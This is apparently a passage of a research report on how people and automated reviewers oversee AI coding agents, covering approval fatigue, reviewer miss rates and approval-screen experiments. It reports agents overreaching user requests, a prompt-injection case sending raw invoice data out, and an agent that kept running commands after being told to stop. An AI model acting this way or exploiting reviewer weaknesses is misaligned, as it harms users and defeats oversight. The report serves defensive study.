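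Wang and colleagues found that most production prompts show a raw command on a single line, which even an attentive person may be unable to judge. The command that runs a project's setup script looks the same whether the script installs a library or empties a folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and some cases involved both. Because all the reports involve harm, they illustrate how prompts fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

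Most ways of reducing prompts have a drawback. Remembering an approval prevents later prompts but permanently widens what the agent may do. Sandboxing avoids this, but it protects only what the sandbox's limits cover. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent, but they favour asking only about risky actions. A research prototype built this way stopped every targeted attack in its tests and lost 2 per cent of its usefulness, but none of the 21 systems had adopted its method by April 2026.

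### What a 97 per cent approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for a piece of work. Anthropic infers that many users approve permission prompts by reflex, because they have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

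Approval fatigue is a plausible explanation, but a high approval rate is weak evidence for it. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get tired, approves 99.1 per cent of the requests it receives, according to Trębacz and colleagues. A user who refuses the three most dangerous requests in every hundred has the same approval rate as one who refuses three at random, so telling them apart requires measuring the share of dangerous requests each one refuses.

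The comparison with plans is also limited evidence. A user who rejects a plan chooses "No, keep planning" and tells Claude what to change, so many rejections may mean only that the user wanted a different design. Users have much less to disagree with in a command to list a folder. The 39 per cent figure still shows that people will push back on an agent when they have a readable proposal and an easy way to amend it.

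Developers' accounts support the fatigue explanation more directly. Practitioners in an earlier survey said they read requests less carefully over time, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit or a need to keep moving, not growing trust. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) later asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review, and 64 per cent said they often do so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected services.

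Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Sixty-one per cent of them often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't fully make up for this, because an agent can delete a table or read a password file without leaving any trace in the code.

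Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Careless developers may run into more problems, so the survey doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives a company little reason to rely on warnings. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, hurried and suspicious ones.

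### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran an experiment to measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was being evaluated. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

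The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers to the reviewer would have helped very little. If either the reviewer or the testers could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer alone. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, where a second check was most needed.

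Testers also refused a smaller share of clearly dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The later rate is only slightly higher than the 3 per cent of all Claude Code prompts that people refuse in ordinary use, though the comparison is loose because the people and settings differ. This result is close to the evasion view's prediction that approvers pass dangerous and harmless requests at about the same rate.

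With so many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6 per cent by only about two points either way. It is harder to apply the figure to other settings, because the testers were not working on their own projects. They had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database, and some may have assumed that a study would not let them do any damage. An engineer looking after her own company's customer records has more reason to read the prompts. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The figure for working engineers could be considerably higher, but the experiment makes it hard to believe that routine prompts catch most dangerous commands.

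The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, since both figures come from the same study. But Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position. If it didn't, the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The comparison with the reviewer also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent and been useless, so the result should be read alongside the rate at which auto mode blocks harmless actions. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the result, commissioned the experiment and published the result in the article that announced auto mode as the new default. Willison accepted that the reviewer beats constant confirmation, but noted that it still missed 11 per cent of the commands and wanted more independent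 confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

A smaller experiment had a different result. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of this overreach than a group that set rules in advance, and an automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more than that group. The people approving actions therefore did at least as well as the automated reviewer, but the 5.6-point gap is too small for a study of this size to show that they were better. These people saw far fewer prompts than a coding session produces, and the prompts described everyday actions such as spending money or deleting something. Low catch rates may result as much from the number and wording of the prompts as from the people reading them.

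### How an automated reviewer works

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode, and current versions of Claude Code start most interactive sessions that way on every plan. These changes supersede Wang and colleagues' observation that no deployed system relies on a model alone to decide whether an action is safe.

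Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the current documentation describe checks ordered to send the reviewer as few actions as possible.

1. Fixed rules come first. The user's permission rules settle most of the actions they match, but auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. Most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, because the user can inspect those edits later.
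3. A fast filter looks at each remaining action and answers only yes or no. Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter objects, a slower check examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

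When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then sees the actions that the reviewer keeps blocking, which deserve more attention than routine commands.

Codex has a similar reviewer, but it judges only requests to go outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says this changes who reviews the requests without giving the agent new permissions. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four denials and stopped to ask a person after the other three, so a person would face three interruptions instead of 720. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in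 the last 50 reviews.

An automated reviewer could instead learn to imitate its user. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data they would let an assistant share, and built a model that predicted their answers with 85.1 per cent accuracy. Imitation suits questions of preference, such as whether a travel service may see the user's date of birth. It is less suitable for dangerous commands, because if people approve 86 per cent of them, a model that copies people faithfully will too.

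### How often the reviewer is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic measured auto mode's errors on three sets of actions. The second check greatly reduced false alarms but let more of the dangerous actions through.

| Actions tested | Error | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
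| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17 per cent miss rate "the honest number" because the 52 actions came from real work. With only about nine misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer might catch more or less often.

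In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user has an advantage over the reviewer here because she knows what she meant.

A low false-alarm rate can still mean that most alarms are false. Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the March error rates, the reviewer would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. An engineer who reads the list of blocked actions would find that five out of six were harmless, and might soon stop reading it. The list is still far shorter than the thousands of prompts it replaces.

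Later tests covered other kinds of failure. In a two-week trial with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic cut the share of artificial attacks its reviewer missed from 12 per cent to 7 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent overreached. The two products can't be ranked on these figures because each company used its own test cases. OpenAI also warns that its reviewer cannot guarantee security and is not meant to detect a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

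In May and June 2026, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded how severe the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Anthropic reports that 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, or worse.

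These figures are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions but 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then be found in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would look worse whenever the systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

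Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their most dangerous work. Those sessions would then contain more harm even if the prompts helped. A person also may not have seen every action in a manual session, since the user's saved rules could let some commands through. The comparison is consistent with the claim that auto mode prevents harm, but a company would have to assign the mode at random to know for certain.

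### Approving less and interrupting more

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found signs that users shift towards this approach as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) that users interrupted rose from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

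Anthropic takes this as evidence that experienced users have changed how they supervise instead of giving up supervision. That is a reasonable interpretation, but part of the rise could occur because users who have turned off the prompts have to interrupt to stop a command that a new user could refuse at the prompt. The company also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action.

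Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for interrupting in a sample of 500,000. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a harmful action was not among the five most common reasons. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern: 65 per cent of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

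Interrupting works well when a mistake develops slowly. If an agent spends 20 minutes rebuilding the wrong part of a program, the user can stop it after five and lose little. Interrupting protects much less against a single command that deletes a table in a second. It can also fail when the agent works slowly enough to interrupt. Summer Yue's agent worked through her inbox for minutes and kept running commands after she told it to stop.

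Claude also stops to ask for clarification. It did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Because the agent chooses when to stop, these pauses help when it detects its own uncertainty but not when it is confidently wrong.

Anthropic used these findings to argue against laws or standards that would make people approve every action, saying such requirements would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and would gain from lighter rules, but the later experiment with testers supports its conclusion about routine prompts. That conclusion does not imply that agents should be able to take every action without approval.

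### Where a person should still decide

In its August article, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves rather than leave them to auto mode. It acknowledged in an earlier account that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. Sixty-five per cent of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

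Wang and colleagues give the main theoretical reason for asking a person rather than an automated reviewer. An instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user cares about, and even a perfect model cannot recover facts that nobody gave it. For example, the billing manager knows about the six o'clock emails, which may not be in the information given to an automated reviewer. Wang and colleagues add that a reviewer built from a language model may share the weaknesses of the agent it checks.

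A person therefore has to supply the missing facts, but not always at a prompt. A fact that applies to every invoice, like the time of the emails, can go into the system's rules once. A prompt is more useful when the relevant fact changes from case to case, like whether a customer has agreed to let the company delete her account.

The advice to keep people in place can still make sense even though testers caught so few dangerous commands, because a person's value as a second check depends on how she reviews. If the automated reviewer misses 11 per cent of dangerous actions, an engineer who catches 60 per cent of those would cut the combined miss rate to 4.4 per cent. If she catches only 5 per cent, as the testers did, the rate stays above 10 per cent. Only the larger improvement is likely to be worth an interruption, and only where a mistake would be permanent.

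A company can improve an approver's chances of catching a bad action by asking her much less often. In its autonomy study, Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million agent actions by business customers and other outside developers, and judged only 0.8 per cent to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would produce four prompts if the company asked only about irreversible ones. The 0.8 per cent figure is only a rough guide, because Claude judged each action without seeing everything that happened afterwards, and half the actions came from software engineering. A company's share could be much higher if its agents mostly send emails or make payments.

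Claude Code can combine human and automated review. In auto mode, an "ask" rule still prompts a person, so an administrator can require human approval for production releases and leave the rest to the automated reviewer. Because such a rule can miss a reworded command, the production database should also block table deletions until an engineer approves them.

Reducing the number of prompts alone will not be enough. About 83 per cent of the testers approved the dangerous command even early in their sessions, before they had much time to tire. An engineer who receives four prompts a day may still approve all of them if each shows a single line of code but not what she could lose.

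## Writing a request that the approver will think about

An approver who sees four requests a day has time to think about each one, but how she uses that time depends on the request's design. She might wait for a button to become active, type a reason into a box or search a log for the relevant line. The company would rather she worked out what the agent's action would do to its customers. Several experiments since 2021 have tested which designs lead people to do this, though mostly on tasks with lower stakes than changing a production database.

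### When every part of a request looks harmless

Wang and colleagues found that most agent systems that pause for approval ask about one command or call at a time. This works if the danger is visible in the command. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests where it may not be. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, an approver has to know what the user originally said and where the file's contents came from.

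Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface and 960 decisions in all.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
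| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last interface shows the user's instruction, quoted at the top, followed by the agent's earlier steps and the exact transfer the agent wants to make. The approver then reads one statement, directly above the buttons, that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. This isn't labeled a violation, so she still has to compare the statement with the instruction. She can open the log entries that support the statement.

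Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the plain log than with the short description, and another 8.3 points lower when the interface arranged the same facts around their effect. The second gain is uncertain: after adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. A company that can't build the arranged version can therefore expect much of the benefit from a log and the original instruction. The arranged version is still attractive because people decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log.

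People took about 17 seconds longer with the fullest request than with the short description, and they answered 82 per cent of questions about the situation correctly, up from 57 per cent. They spent the extra time reading facts relevant to the decision. They also found the fullest request harder work, rating their workload at 43 on a 100-point scale, compared with 27 for the short description.

People also became more willing to refuse harmless requests, which matters more when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose ten of a company's next 1,000 requests are dangerous. At the rates in the experiment, approvers who read the fullest request instead of the short description would stop about three more dangerous requests, but they would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours reading. That could be worthwhile if each dangerous request would destroy customers' records,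 but not if the requests were for corrections that an engineer can reverse in ten minutes.

These rates may also be too optimistic. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Even with the short description, they stopped 45 per cent of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers, who saw one planted command among routine prompts, stopped under 14 per cent. The dangers also differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but an approver who has seen nothing wrong for a month is more like the testers. Hossain and colleagues also relied on unpaid volunteers from social media and did not register their analysis in advance.

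The arranged request did not help when the breach depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved seven of 30 of these unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the arranged version. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files before reaching an outsider, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a diagram or a step-by-step account for these cases.

### Who writes the summary

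In the experiment, every statement of the combined effect was correct. In a working system, software would have to generate these statements by recording what the agent does and tracing which files came from which data. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor and tested it separately, without human participants. It flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When it could observe only part of the agent's activity, the share of multi-step violations it caught fell from 86 to 64 per cent.

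An approver who trusts a wrong summary might miss a danger she would have found in the log. The experiment did not test this, and Hossain and colleagues call it a necessary next study. Until that study is done, a summary should link to its evidence and state what the monitor could not observe.

The monitor can also block actions itself. With blocking turned on, one of the two agents in the test carried out unsafe actions in six of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate runs, down from 104. People saw different cases, so these results don't prove that software judges better than they do. But the results suggest a sensible division of work, which Hossain and colleagues also propose, in which the software blocks what it can establish is forbidden and a person decides the cases where evidence is missing, using a request that describes what is missing.

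### Choosing to be asked later

Approvers who write rules in advance can block less of an agent's overreach than those who decide at the moment of action, though a company might prefer rules because deciding well in the moment takes half a minute of concentration. In Yan's experiment with 113 people, 35 set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Everyone supervised the same simulated day, and the people who had set rules blocked less overreach than those who decided on every action individually or those helped by an automated reviewer.

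Participants deferred most decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 245 overreaching actions they faced, the "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 triggered approval prompts. Participants approved 133 of those 199, or 67 per cent.

| Overreaching action | Approved by people asked every time | Approved by people with an automated reviewer | Approved by rule-writers who were asked |
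|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

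Approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the rule-writers saw about 11 prompts each, while the people asked every time saw 18. The rule-writers weren't obviously in more of a hurry either. They spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight for the people asked every time, though the two groups saw a different mix of actions. Reducing the number of prompts was not enough here to make people more careful with those that remained.

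Selection explains some of the difference. Participants who strongly objected to an agent reading private messages could choose "never" and would not see a prompt about it, so the people who answered those prompts were more permissive. But selection cannot explain why the rule-writers blocked less overreach overall, because the overall figure includes everything their "never" rules stopped.

The order of events suggests another explanation. All participants first answered eight questions about what they would want an assistant to do, and the rule-writers then set their rules before the simulated day began. Someone who has just told an agent to ask first may regard the asking as the safeguard and feel less need to examine each request. The evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Rule-writers received 56 prompts about kinds of action they had said beforehand the agent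 should never take, and they approved 24.

The groups also differed in ways unrelated to writing rules. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically for the rule-writers. People who were asked about every action saw these alongside the overreach, and the contrast may have made an unrequested purchase stand out. People with the automated reviewer knew they were prompted only when it was uncertain about an action, so every prompt was a mild warning. For the rule-writers, a prompt meant only that an action had matched a rule they had written. Yan compared three complete designs, so the study could not isolate the effect of any one feature.

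A smaller concern is that Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone. Among the people assigned at random, who included only 16 rule-writers, the gap between rule-writers and people asked every time was 25 percentage points, compared with 20 when the late recruits were included, so the late recruits did not create the result. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap with people asked every time remained statistically reliable, but the gap with the automated-reviewer group did not.

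Firm "never" rules also caused problems, blocking 11 actions that the user's own tasks required. For private information, "never" would have blocked no required action on the simulated day, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". That was reasonable, because they could not know in advance what the agent would need, but they later approved most of what it asked to read.

Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a company cannot find this problem by asking approvers whether they are satisfied. Yan suggests that the screen for setting rules should preview the requests an "ask" rule would send back. The software could also propose narrower rules based on past answers, such as allowing messages to one recipient and asking about new ones. For reversible actions, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel and then a chance to undo.

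A rule such as "never delete anything" also requires software that can recognise a deletion. Yan built a classifier, separate from the experiment, that reads a tool's name, description and input format and labels what the tool can do. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine it, its labels exactly matched human reviewers' labels for 69 per cent and had the main action right for 90 per cent. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and stopped 4 per cent of those it should have let through. When Yan ran it ten times on each of ten ambiguous tools, the action labels for five of them changed between runs. The participants' results don't include these errors, because the experiment used labels that Yan had checked beforehand. In a real product, people would approve too much and the classifier would also miss some actions.

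### Making people think before they accept

Researchers who study how people use AI advice have tried a more direct method called cognitive forcing, which means designing a screen so that a person has to think before accepting a suggestion. In the best-known experiment, from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

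When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people using the three forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. But people who answered the same questions without AI were right 49 per cent of the time, so forcing recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs made no significant difference to performance. Approvers would be in a similar position with an agent whose requests are usually sound, as most of their extra effort would go into requests that were fine.

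Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about protecting people from manipulative chatbots, summarises a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. The recommendations biased their judgements, and none of the three forcing designs tested reduced this bias. The paper also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. The second finding fits the results of Hossain and colleagues, whose participants did better when the request showed them the evidence.

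The experiment that most closely resembles reviewing an agent's work is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). In it, 214 people received AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

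People who looked for assumptions judged the plans more accurately than people who answered the "what if" question, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions question. But neither question reliably beat the "Proceed" button, and asking both did not help. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the order reversed, and the odds of an accurate judgement were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. A company should not base its form on a result that changes direction with the statistical model. It can't rely on users' opinions either, since participants found the "what if" question more helpful even though it did worse in the unadjusted comparison.

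### Waiting and typing

A delay is the easiest friction to add, because a programmer only has to disable the "Allow" button for a while. In the meal experiment, the 30-second wait did not perform detectably worse than the other two forcing designs. But participants had a photograph to look at and a question they could work on while they waited.

People without such a task seem to use the time poorly. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that began answering after two, nine or 20 seconds. The length of the wait had no detectable effect on how people used the chatbot. People who waited nine or 20 seconds rated its answers as more thoughtful than people who waited two seconds did, although the delay was artificial. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, only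 five described using it productively, for example to reread the instructions. A pause before an agent's request appears could therefore make the request seem better considered than it is.

In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), Su, Rimell and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate waiting from thinking. They asked 398 people to write an essay and then find errors in AI-written passages on the same subject. In one group, people could have the chatbot write text only after their own draft contained a position and a supporting claim. In another, they gained this option after the same delays, whatever they had written. Many people in the second group did not use the time to develop an argument. Of the 60 who gained the option before submitting their essays, 38 had not yet written a position and a supporting claim, and 16 of those had written nothing.

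In the later error-finding task, people who had been required to write first took 17.4 minutes on average, compared with 20.3 for the delay group and 22.2 for people who had the full chatbot from the start. All three groups were about equally accurate. Writing first saved no time overall, because people who had to do it spent nearly five minutes longer on their essays than people with the full chatbot. They also reported more effort, but not significantly more frustration. The comparison with the delay group is weaker because Su and colleagues recruited that group separately and a timer fault stopped 14 of its 94 members from receiving the feature.

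Requiring text does not guarantee thought either. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people try six kinds of friction, all of which made short writing tasks slower and more frustrating than an ordinary chatbot did. One version rejected any message shorter than 20 words. A participant complained of writing "things for the sake of writing things", another padded messages with strings of repeated letters, and a third pasted in the chatbot's earlier answers. Chen and Gero conclude from the interviews that effort put into the task helped, while effort put into satisfying the interface got in the way.

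Many approval forms have a required "reason" box, sometimes with a minimum length. Engineers are likely to treat it much as these participants treated the 20-word rule, and those with an agent can have it fill in the box. A question with a short, checkable answer, such as "When did someone last restore this backup?", is harder to answer with padding.

In the meal experiment, people tended to give lower trust and preference ratings to the designs that better helped them resist bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit was uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding thought, forcing raised the share of correct answers on misleading questions from 2 to 11 per cent for the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement ingredient. Among those who enjoy it less, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent was not statistically significant. A company that makes every request demanding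 will annoy its approvers and may improve the decisions of only some, so it should keep the demanding version for actions that nobody can undo.

### The same request, before and after

Suppose a pricing error has put wrong totals on 18 unsent invoices. An engineer tells the coding agent to correct them and get them ready to send, and adds that billing must check the totals before anything goes to customers. The agent corrects the totals with the permission it already has. Because the billing system emails pending invoices at six every evening, the company now holds each corrected invoice until the next day. At 17:40 the agent, still trying to get the invoices ready, asks to remove the hold. A typical approval prompt would show the billing manager one line:

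> Allow coding agent to set "hold" to "no" on 18 invoices? Reason: prepare invoices for sending.

She might well approve it, because the agent is working on the right invoices, the change is small, and the reason given is true but incomplete. The request below follows the principles of Hossain and colleagues, and adds a way to undo the change and an expiry time.

| Part of the request | What the billing manager sees |
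|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Correct these 18 invoices and get them ready to send. Billing must check the totals before anything goes to customers." |
| Exact action | Change "hold" from "yes" to "no" on 18 invoices, with a link to the list |
| Combined effect | The agent changed the totals on these invoices at 17:15. If it removes the hold now, the billing system will email the new totals to 18 customers at 18:00 |
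| Evidence | Links to the log of changed totals and the email schedule. The log shows nobody in billing opening the invoices since 17:15, but would not show a check on a printed copy |
| Way back | An engineer can restore the hold in a minute until 18:00. Nobody can recall the emails after that |
| Expiry | The permission covers one change to each listed invoice and ends at 17:55. If nobody answers by then, the request lapses and the hold stays |
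| Question to answer before approving | Who in billing checked the new totals? |

The manager can now see the conflict between the instruction and the effect without reading any code. As with temporary access, the system that issues permissions should fill in the table from its own records. It should also recheck the action just before it runs, so that approval for these 18 invoices does not cover a nineteenth that the agent adds later.

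The manager can answer the question at the end in a few seconds if somebody has checked the totals, but cannot answer truthfully and still approve the request if nobody has. No experiment has tested this exact layout, so the company should plant a few unsafe requests and see whether approvers catch more of them with the new form than with the old one.

The form needs to let the approver change the request as well as allow or deny it. Having that option may help explain why people reject an agent's plans more often than its single commands. Here the manager could keep the hold until ten the next morning and check the totals first thing.

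If similar requests keep arriving, the company should stop asking the manager to approve each one. The engineers can set the database to block the release of a corrected invoice until someone in billing has recorded a check. This settles in advance a decision that an "ask" rule would leave to her at 17:40, when she is busy.

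## Releasing a new capability in stages

The billing manager can judge a request to release 18 invoices because the request lists them, but she can't judge two years of invoice corrections this way because most of those invoices don't exist yet. With staged release, a company can make this kind of decision gradually. It first releases the capability to a few users, or with little autonomy, and expands it only when the results meet a stated condition. This spreads the friction over weeks or months, whereas change review puts most of it before the grant.

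A stage needs a limited group or scope, something to measure, a threshold, a person who decides whether to continue, and a way to withdraw the capability. If nobody sets the threshold in advance, whoever is keen to continue can call almost any result good enough. Without a way to withdraw the capability, the company may discover a fault it can no longer correct.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a digital health company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients upload photographs of their faces and answer health questions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments. It does not handle severe acne or prescribe oral medicines. Within these limits, physicians check the system's work less as the number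 of patients grows.

| Stage | Patients | What a physician does | When a physician could see a wrong prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | Before it does any harm |
| 2 | Up to the 500th, or about 500 more | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them | Within about a day |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample each week | Within about a week if it is in the sample, otherwise perhaps never |

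Accounts differ on where the second stage ends. Becker's Hospital Review says the stage ends at the 500th patient, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says it covers roughly the next 500.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) suspends some state rules for Nolla for twelve months, but only for the services in Nolla's proposal. Any change to that proposal needs every party's signature. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the system. Utah cannot waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions about whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

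ASCO AI in Oncology and KSL describe Nolla's stages by numbers of patients, and neither reports an error rate that would keep it in the first stage. Reaching the hundredth patient shows only that a hundred people signed up, though the safety protocol attached to the agreement may set a stricter test.

### What a hundred clean cases can rule out

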